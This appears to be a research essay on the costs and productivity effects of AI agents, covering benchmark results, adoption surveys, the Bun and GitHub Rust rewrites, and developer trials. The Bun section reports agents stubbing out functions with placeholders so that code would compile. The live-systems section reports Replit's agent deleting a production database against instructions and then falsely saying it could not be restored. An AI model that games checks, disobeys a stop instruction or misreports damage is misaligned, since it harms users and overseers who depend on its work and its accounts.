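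These figures probably make the agents look somewhat better than they are, because researchers chose which tasks to hand over and are unlikely to have chosen many that looked hopeless. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune's (2026) report on OpenAI's September figures. An employer has to include those interventions in the cost of checking.

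But the success rate on shorter tasks doubled in seven months. If the success rate on inference code rose at the same pace, it would reach 50% by the following May, and using AI would then save money even if each check of its work took almost an hour and a half.

### The same task several times

Consistency matters most to a business that wants to automate a job and stop supervising it. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, tested 28 models on office tasks, running each task five times and counting it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. In its mid-2026 results, Fable 5 solved 57.8% of tasks, Opus 4.8 solved 50.1%, and the GPT-5.5 models solved 46–48%.

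With this score, the average success rate could be anywhere from 57.8% to about 92%. It would be 57.8% if Fable 5 always failed at the remaining 42.2% of tasks, and the company could then find out which tasks Fable 5 can do and give it only those. The average would be about 92% if Fable 5 failed at each of the remaining tasks only once in five runs. Most runs would then succeed, but more than two in five tasks would sometimes go wrong, so the company would have to keep checking them.

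Coding agents have recently been more consistent on short, well-defined jobs. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) published the results of 17 models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a widely used toolkit for building web applications, on the Rails website. Each task was run three times.

| Model | Successful runs | Cost of all 63 runs | Cost per success | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | $1.29 | 5.4 minutes |
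| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | $2.07 | 9.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | $2.56 | 6.8 minutes |

Fable 5.1 solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. It failed the other task on all three runs and had two failures among these 20, so it solved 18 or 19 tasks on every run. If an engineer would need an hour for such a task, at $150, a company using Fable 5.1 would save money as long as checking its work took less than about 55 minutes. Code can pass a test without being good, but at these prices the cost of tokens hardly matters.

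### Where AI already saves money

Whether AI saves money on a particular kind of work depends mostly on how long the work takes to check and how much an unnoticed error costs.

| | An error costs little | An error costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Quick to check** | Simple charts, first drafts, small internal tools | Account reconciliation, code changes with thorough tests |
| **Slow to check** | Background research, summaries of long documents | Legal advice, research conclusions, protection of customer data |

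AI is already reliable enough to save money on much of the work that is quick to check. Epoch's charts and the Rails tasks are good examples, and OpenAI's monitoring tasks probably qualify if a researcher can confirm a warning quickly. Expensive errors matter less here because the check will usually catch them. An accountant can let an agent reconcile the accounts if the totals have to match the bank's, though matching totals won't reveal a payment recorded under the wrong customer.

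AI is almost reliable enough to save money on routine office work. Zapier, which sells software for connecting office applications, tests models on such tasks. On its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the best model for each department scores between 43% in human resources and 68% in marketing and operations. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gets 45% of customer-support tasks right, at a promotional price of about 85 cents per task. If an employee who costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes for one of these tasks, Argon saves money only if checking each result takes less than about three minutes 40 seconds. That is realistic for a draft reply, which an employee can read before sending. It is harder when the agent has already changed records in several programs, because the employee has to find the changes and undo the wrong ones.

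Background research is slow to check, but a company may reasonably check only part of it if errors would do little harm. A manager who wants a rough list of possible suppliers loses little if one of them has closed. The company would need to check the whole list if it were about to sign a contract with a supplier on it.

Saving money with AI is hardest when work is slow to check and mistakes are expensive. A lawyer who has to reread an 80-page contract to verify a summary has already done most of the work, and a missed clause could cost far more than the summary saved. Cheaper tokens barely help, and a better model helps only if the lawyer has good evidence that it rarely misses anything. Gathering that evidence requires carefully checking many contracts.

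Companies can make some of this work cheaper to check. If the agent has to quote the clause behind each statement in its summary, the lawyer can verify those statements in minutes. In the $200 example, cutting the cost of checking from $150 to $50 lowers the break-even success rate from 77.5% to 27.5%. But the lawyer can use the quotations to check only what the summary says, and would still have to read the contract to find a clause the agent left out.

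## What businesses have gained and lost by relying on AI

If AI already saves money on work that is quick to check, companies that use it a lot should be better off. But a company that says it uses AI may have only tried it, may use it regularly, or may rely on it. A shop owner who once asked a chatbot for a slogan has tried it. If she drafts a newsletter with it every week, she uses it regularly, though she could still write the newsletter herself. A company relies on AI when its work stops if the AI fails, as it would at an online shop that had replaced its support staff with an agent.

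### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a national sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17–20% said they had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, citing a government working paper, reports that the share reached just over 21% in the second quarter, close to what businesses had predicted six months earlier.

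Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", but it now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only to draft emails could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so figures from before and after the change don't form a single trend.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment. By August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used it, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

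In the European Union, 20% of enterprises with 10 or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before, according to EU statistics agency figures in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat*. National rates ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The most common use was analysing written text, which 11.8% of enterprises did (The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*).

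Surveys of workers and executives give much higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure with a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of their firms used AI.

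| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks, second quarter of 2026 | just over 21% |
| EU enterprises with 10 or more employees that used AI, 2025 | 20% |
| Firms in the four-country executive survey that use AI | about 70% |
| US employees who use AI at work at all, mid-2026 | 52% |
| US employees who use AI at work every day, mid-2026 | 15% |

The two figures for employees come from the polling company Gallup, as cited by Estrada. They are compatible with the Census figure because many people work for large firms, and because managers may not know about employees' chatbot use or may not count it. The gap between 52% and 15% shows how much of the use is occasional.

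None of these surveys measures reliance on AI. Gartner comes a little closer with its finding that 22% of organisations have successfully spread AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach, but even those organisations might be able to operate without it.

### What companies report gaining

More than 80% of the firms in *Firm Data on AI* reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%. The paper came out before most of the growth in agent use during 2026, so its findings about the previous three years are already dated.

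A gain of 1.4% is worth $1,680 a year for an employee who costs $120,000. That is about 12 times what the median company on Ramp spends on AI per employee, but less than a tenth of Uber's $18,000 cap. An average gain could therefore pay for ordinary use of AI, but the heaviest users need much larger gains to cover their costs.

In mid-2026 Gartner surveyed 2,002 chief information officers and other technology executives. Only 13% said their organisation had realised "significant or transformational value" from AI (Gibson, 2026, *'Volume is not value' when it comes to AI*). Gartner estimates that any one use of AI has a one in five chance of success. If a company spends $100,000 on each of five projects and one succeeds, that project has to bring in $500,000 for the company to break even.

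Few companies are ready to stop AI projects that deliver little value. Only 31% of the CIOs surveyed had rules for ending a pilot project, and 17% had rules for abandoning a low-value system already in use. CIOs with such rules were more than twice as likely to belong to Gartner's best-performing group. The rules may have helped, or well-run companies may be more likely to write them.

The same survey provides little evidence that AI is already shrinking technology departments. Gartner found that 40% of respondents expected to employ more IT staff in 2027, which it attributes to companies wanting more technology work as AI makes that work cheaper. Only 4% planned to redesign jobs around AI agents, according to Torres (2026), in *CIOs unprepared for agentic workforce shift*.

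Chief executives seem more patient than these results suggest. In another Gartner survey, of 203 chief executives and other senior leaders, 44% struggled to show stakeholders financial returns from AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns*). Yet 75% planned to spend more on technology (凤凰网, 2026, *Gartner：多数CEO难量化AI回报，但近四分之三仍决定继续加大技术投入*).

### Why executives, staff and accounts disagree

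Suppose 500 employees, each costing $60 an hour, save two hours a week with AI. They can truthfully report saving $60,000 worth of time a week. The AI bill will appear in the company's accounts at once, but the savings won't appear unless the company sells more, hires fewer people or pays for fewer hours. Employees may spend the time on more careful work, which has some value but is hard to measure.

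Executives have to judge the result from both kinds of evidence, but roughly 11% of organisations in the Gartner survey on spreading AI didn't know what their own function had spent on it in 2025. A sales manager and a finance director can also fairly disagree about whether a project succeeded, because one looks at sales and the other at costs. Estrada describes a retailer that tested an AI product-recommendation system in a few shops. Sales rose, but the retailer also received a monthly cloud bill in the millions.

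Surveys also set different standards for success. Among the uses of AI in Gartner's figures, managing IT assets and costs had the most reports of a positive return, at 40%. TechInformed notes that Gartner didn't publicly define how large a positive return had to be. A company that saved $1,000 after costs might count, but it probably wouldn't claim "transformational value". Many companies could therefore have made small gains despite the low figures, which are strong evidence only against the idea that most companies have already changed their finances with AI.

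### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Individual projects are easier to judge because someone can count the cost and inspect the result. Bun is a program for running and packaging software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Its command-line program gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. In Zig, programmers must remember to release memory that a program no longer needs, and mistakes had caused crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust releases much of this memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code containing many of these mistakes.

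Sumner had 535,496 lines to translate. He spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, which wrote them down for other agents to follow. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each change, and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong.

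The agents needed frequent correction. Early on, some ran commands that overwrote other agents' work, so Sumner banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, so he changed the reviewers' instructions. In general, he fixed the process that produced the faults instead of editing the code by hand. He also read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the agents hadn't skipped any tests.

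Those tests made the project possible. Bun had about 60,000 of them, with more than a million separate checks, and they were written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later only 23 did, and Sumner merged the new version 11 days after starting.

He puts the AI bill at about $165,000 at list prices. The agents read 5.9 billion new tokens and 72 billion repeated ones, and wrote 690 million. Prices of $10 per million new tokens, $1 per million repeated tokens and $50 per million written tokens would give almost exactly his total. Without the discount for repeated tokens, the bill would have been about $814,000.

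Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. At $300,000 each, that is $900,000, more than five times the $165,000 AI bill. But he says he would never have approved a year-long rewrite, and would have kept fixing memory errors one at a time. The real gain is therefore a more stable program, which is harder to price than the engineers' time. The AI bill also excludes work after the merge, including 11 rounds of security review and repairs to 19 new faults.

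One of those faults came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The test suite didn't catch the fault. But the new version also fixed 128 existing bugs. After 2,000 builds of a sample project in one session, it used 609 megabytes of memory, compared with 6,745 for the old version.

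Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model he used, so he has a conflict of interest. But users can check parts of his account. Anthropic put the Rust version into Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own copy.

### GitHub's slower rewrite

GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The move took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Unlike Sumner, GitHub replaced the program piece by piece. An interface between the two languages let old and new parts run together, so GitHub could keep releasing updates during the move.

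Headlines about GitHub's migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust credited one engineer and $120,000 of tokens (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer drove most of the work but had a team behind him. At $150 an hour, 14.5 full weeks of his time would cost another $87,000, not counting anyone else's. The new code also arrived at about 55,000 lines a week, far more than one reviewer could read closely, so GitHub must have depended heavily on tests.

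The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two for the rewrite, which implies a large saving even with those costs included. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, GitHub's own account, Toub (2026) says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents.

AI is unusually well suited to rewriting software because the old version already shows what the program should do. Compilers and tests catch many of the errors with little effort, and engineers can divide the work among dozens of agents. Finishing quickly also leaves less time for the old version to change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that the new one must copy. A company building a new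 product has no old version to test against, so it should expect a smaller saving.

### When an agent damages a live system

Mistakes do more damage when an agent can change a system that customers are using. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent. Although he had told it to make no further changes, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

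The agent directly caused the damage, but it could do so only because it had access to the live data. An instruction in a conversation can't block an agent's actions. Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one, so that an agent that disobeyed would destroy only test data.

Amazon had a similar problem even with professional engineers in charge. In December 2025 its engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system, and the agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that this led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon said the interruption affected only a tool that customers in one region use to track their cloud spending, and blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions rather than the AI. It then began requiring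 a second person to approve access to live systems.

Amazon's explanation is reasonable but incomplete. A person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but companies often give agents broad permissions so that they can work without waiting for approval. Each added approval makes an agent safer but reduces the time it saves. Neither company published a figure for its loss, so the losses cannot be compared with what the agents had saved.

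### Depending on a supplier

A company that builds something with AI can keep using the result even if it loses access to the model. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that US export controls made the model used to port Bun to Rust unavailable, but the Rust code runs without it. A company whose product calls a model for each customer depends on continued access.

Outages are the simplest risk. A supplier with 99.5% uptime is unavailable for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. A company that can switch to a second supplier with the same uptime would lose access for only about a minute a month, provided the two suppliers' outages are unrelated. It would lose more time if both suppliers used the same cloud provider or if its own switching software failed. An employee who reaches a usage limit also loses access, even though the supplier is working.

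Suppliers can also withdraw access to a model. In June 2025 Windsurf, which sold a coding tool, said Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Windsurf had to find capacity through other companies and steer some customers towards a Google model. A long contract might have given it more time, but it would also have fixed the prices Windsurf paid when market prices were likely to fall.

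A drop in quality is harder to notice than a lost connection. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that three technical faults had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Customers could still reach the model, and its name hadn't changed. A company can detect this kind of decline by regularly running a fixed set of its own tasks and comparing the results.

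Government restrictions worry companies outside the United States more than those inside it. In a 2025 Gartner survey of more than 2,500 technology executives, half of those outside the country expected regional factors to change how they dealt with suppliers, compared with 31% of those inside it, according to IT-Online. Customers may also worry about their data. Nadella, who was promoting Microsoft's alternative at the time, warned that companies using AI hand over proprietary information as well as paying for tokens, according to ABC News.

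An open-weight model on a company's own computers offers the strongest protection against withdrawal, but it may do the work less well. Suppose that in the earlier example of a $200 job, the usual model succeeds 80% of the time and the replacement 50%. The average cost per job rises from $95 to $155, which is still less than the $200 it costs without AI. If the replacement succeeds less than 27.5% of the time, using it costs more than having people do the work, and the company should give the work back to them, provided it still employs people who can do it.

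## How much AI tools help professional programmers

Premise B1 is that engineers with the same tools do not pull far ahead of non-engineers. The more AI helps engineers, the harder it becomes for the hospital administrator with her shift scheduler to match them. Researchers have measured AI's effect on programmers' productivity since 2022. Their results range from slower work to a 17-fold rise in the amount of code, depending on the tool, the kind of work and what they counted.

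Researchers have measured productivity in many different ways. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of developer productivity or something close to it, while a typical study used about five. Some researchers ask developers how productive they feel, while others time their tasks or count how many they finish in a week. A percentage change in time isn't the same as a percentage change in output. A programmer who needs 50% less time per task can finish 100% more tasks in the same period, while one who needs 19% more time finishes 16% fewer.

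### Trials of autocomplete in 2022 and 2023

The earliest results are about autocomplete. They are dated now that most of the interest is in agents, but several come from randomised trials. Because chance decides who gets the tool in these trials, the group with AI is unlikely to have simply been more able or more enthusiastic.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment from May and June 2022 in which 95 freelance programmers were hired to write a simple web server in JavaScript. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot. Each attempt had to pass 12 automatic checks, and faster programmers earned more, up to $160. Among those who finished, the average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% interval: 21–89%). However, the experiment tested only one small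 task, which didn't require knowledge of any existing program.

Work inside a company is a harder test. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three randomised trials of Copilot's autocomplete, with a total of 4,867 developers. Microsoft started the first in September 2022, and Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer followed in 2023. Each company gave some developers access before others, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week. Because many developers ignored the offer (at Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks), the researchers scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on people who used Copilot.

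| Company | Change in completed pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | +18% | 19 points |
| Electronics manufacturer | +54% | 43 points |
| All three combined | +26% | 10.3 points |

The standard error shows how much an estimate would vary by chance from one trial to the next. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the combined result is compatible with a gain of about 6% to 46%. Accenture abandoned another trial after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. That trial's very rough estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, and including it would reduce the combined gain to 21%.

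### Sixteen developers who were slower with AI

A developer can complete more pull requests just by splitting one change into several. METR's trial in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by fixing the tasks in advance. The researchers recruited 16 developers of large open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. On average, the developers had worked on their program for five years, and it had about 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, averaging two hours each. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

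Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Economists who read a description of the trial predicted a 39% saving, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers relied too much on AI because they were optimistic about it. They also knew their programs so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best. The programs were large and complex, and AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that their developers had built up. AI's code was also often not good enough. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its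 code. More than half had never used Cursor before, but those who had slowed down by a similar amount.

These causes help explain why the trial and the web-server experiment had different results. The freelancers started from a nearly empty project, and Becker and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from many similar servers. They say their result is consistent with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar programs. The trial is strong evidence about one kind of work with early-2025 models, but a weak guide to what engineers can do with the agents of late 2026.

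### Why the repeat trial broke down

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither rules out that AI made no difference. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the experiment and found a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time.

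METR itself calls the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that would ban AI on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, and another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

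Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on two of them and 5% on the other eight. The average saving is 16%, but if the developer withholds the first two tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%. The absence of some developers from the trial probably also lowers the measured saving, since those who expect the most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

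METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers lost less money by refusing. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much. The refusals show that developers strongly preferred to work with AI, but they are poor evidence of its effect on speed, because developers in the first trial wrongly believed that AI had sped them up.

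### What programmers believe about their own speed

Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect and show some of the largest gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much the value of their work had increased were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

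These answers are compatible. A researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of three days. The researcher would never have spent three days on it, so the dashboard can't have been worth three days' pay. The more often people use AI for such optional jobs, the more their speed overstates the value of what they produce.

METR gives reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work it could inspect, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. But participants in Peng and colleagues' web-server experiment underestimated their gain, putting it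 at 35%, well below what the researchers measured.

Records of what people did with AI avoid some of these problems. In another study, METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff and had an AI model estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the staff's productivity gains. The estimates cover only work the staff gave to Claude Code, which is probably the work that suits it best.

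Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before agents, and that the new code is no wordier than the old.

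### Agents at Microsoft in 2026

Merged pull requests are a better measure than lines of code, because they count only changes that are ready for the main program. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva used this measure in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) to study Microsoft's rollout of two agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, to its engineers in early 2026. They studied engineers who were using either agent in the second week of January. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without an agent, based on the records of colleagues who used neither.

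Over the next four months the adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (95% interval: 14.5–33.7%). The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be chance. An earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found that the gains faded within three months, but these mostly lasted. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and an agent in their code editors. The 24% is therefore the gain from adding a newer kind of agent, and the gain over an engineer with no AI could be larger.

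The engineers weren't randomly assigned to use the agents, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. As a check, the researchers analysed the data as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, and found no gain from that date. They also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Some of that difference may arise because engineers had more work, or easier work, in the weeks when they used agents more. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), an earlier Microsoft study, accounted for the hours that engineers spent coding and still found more pull requests in weeks of heavier Copilot use.

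All these researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, so there is reason to be particularly cautious about their finding that Copilot CLI gave more than twice the gain of Claude Code. But the overall gain of 24% is modest compared with the gains programmers report for themselves, and it is close to the 26% from the trials of autocomplete.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and counted their work at each stage, from lines of code to releases, because a merged change still has to reach users. In a matched event study, they paired each developer who began using an AI tool with another who had been about as active and had never visibly used one, then compared how the output of the two changed. They took the second developer's records from exactly a year earlier because a developer who appears not to use AI in 2025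 may be using it privately, which would hide part of its effect.

The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool. The last column sums the three effects, because developers who adopt a newer tool usually keep the older ones.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Unattended agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
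| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none | about +30% |

With all three tools, a developer changed about 17 times as many lines of code but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Wordy AI code could explain part of the rise in lines, but not why commits rose 180% and releases only 30%. The estimated gains in releases have standard errors of 4 percentage points for autocomplete and 3 for agents, so both gains are probably real but small. There is no release figure for unattended agents because they can't publish releases.

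Developers often adopt a tool when they are starting a busy project, which could make any tool look useful. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Commits jumped after developers bought a paid GitHub plan, but the increase soon disappeared. Commits also rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software so it runs on different computers. Docker itself may help developers, but even if timing explained the whole rise, most of the 109% gain in commits from agents would remain.

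The company trials of autocomplete are another check on the matched method, which doesn't seem to exaggerate gains consistently. The matched study found a 36% gain in commits, while the trials found 14%, with a standard error of 10 points. For pull requests, the matched study found a smaller gain than the trials, 11% compared with 26%.

The averages reflect small contributors more than the busiest engineers. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more commits. In the study, agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. This is one reason the study's gains are so much larger than Microsoft's 24%. Another is that Microsoft's comparison group already had AI in their code editors.

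Demirer and colleagues also looked at the earliest users of Claude Code. Their gain rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, and the researchers credit the model rather than the users' growing experience. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It points out that most earlier experiments compared work with AI to work without it, which can't show what a better model adds. If Demirer and colleagues are right, each new model raises the standard that the hospital administrator has to match, though it may also help her.

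### Why much more code makes little more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of a production line. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Extra code is useless without extra review when the elasticity is zero, but can replace almost all the review when it is very high. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to the zero case.

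A simplified example has a single stage, with AI output and human effort given equal weight:

final output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of AI output and H the amount of human effort, each as a multiple of its starting level. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If AI output doubles and human effort stays the same, the sum in brackets is ½ × 0.125 + ½ × 1 = 0.5625, and final output is 1.21, a gain of 21%. If AI output becomes unlimited, the first term falls to zero and final output is 1.26, a gain of 26%, which is only 5 percentage points more than the gain from doubling AI output. If AI output and human effort both double, final output doubles too.

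The equal weights are only for illustration. When the researchers fitted the model to their autocomplete results, the output of the previous stage got a weight of 0.75, which raises the limit at a single stage to 59%. But code passes through five stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one. With the fitted numbers, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if AI only wrote code. That is close to the 10% they observed for autocomplete.

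Agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that limit, probably by helping at later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers. Unattended agents, which submit whole pull requests, raised pull requests by more than commits. This supports the view that the human bottleneck will shrink as AI takes on more of the process. The model may also overstate the bottleneck, because it holds human effort at each stage fixed, while a real team can move people from writing code to reviewing it.

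By the same formula, premise B1 requires that non-engineers get better at the human part of the work or that AI take it over. Suppose the hospital administrator does that part half as well as an engineer (H = 0.5). With unlimited AI code, her final output is 0.63, compared with the engineer's 1.26. She couldn't write code at all without AI, so it has raised her output from nothing to half the engineer's. However, a better code-writing agent won't bring her any closer.

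*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. An engineer who understands less of a program will be slower to review the next change to it, which may later offset some of the productivity gain.

### More new apps, but no more use of them

If AI helps people make more software, more new apps should appear in app stores. Demirer and colleagues collected monthly figures from four of them. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 until early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play fell for a long time, reaching about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then rose to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed little change.

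The total number of ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months was flat or falling in all the stores, so the average new app attracted less use than before. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. On Chrome, the share with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The researchers can't tell whether many of the additional apps are poor or people have too little time and attention to find the good ones. Ratings and downloads are also poor measures of value, since a free app with eight users might save each of them hours a week. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for much professional programming.

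The stores don't record who made each app either. Some of the new apps probably come from people who couldn't have made one before, so the figures don't measure only AI's effect on engineers. But they make it hard to argue that the rise in coding has already led to a similar rise in useful consumer software.

### Whether beginners or experts gain more

Studies disagree about which programmers AI helps most. If it mostly helps the least experienced, it may narrow the gap between engineers and everyone else, but if it mostly helps experts, premise B1 is doubtful.

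| Study | Tool and period | Less experienced or less active | More experienced or more active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete at Microsoft, 2022–2023 | +40% pull requests (junior staff) | +7% (senior staff) |
| Demirer and colleagues | Agents working alongside, 2025–2026 | +217% commits (least active quarter) | +62% (most active quarter) |
| Daniotti and colleagues | AI-written Python code, 2019–2024 | no significant change in commits | +6.2% |

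The results that favour experts come from *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers trained a program to recognise Python functions, or small blocks of code, that AI had written. They applied it to the open-source work of about 100,000 American developers and compared each developer's output across quarters. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of these functions. Going from no AI to that level of use was associated with 3.6% more commits. The whole gain came from experienced developers, even though newcomers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for only 27%.

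The evidence on both sides is weaker than it looks. Cui and colleagues found a large gap between the gains of junior and senior staff, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight even if both groups had gained equally. Daniotti and colleagues' program sometimes labels human code as AI code, or the reverse. These errors make the effects of AI look smaller than they are, so the study could have missed a small gain among newcomers.

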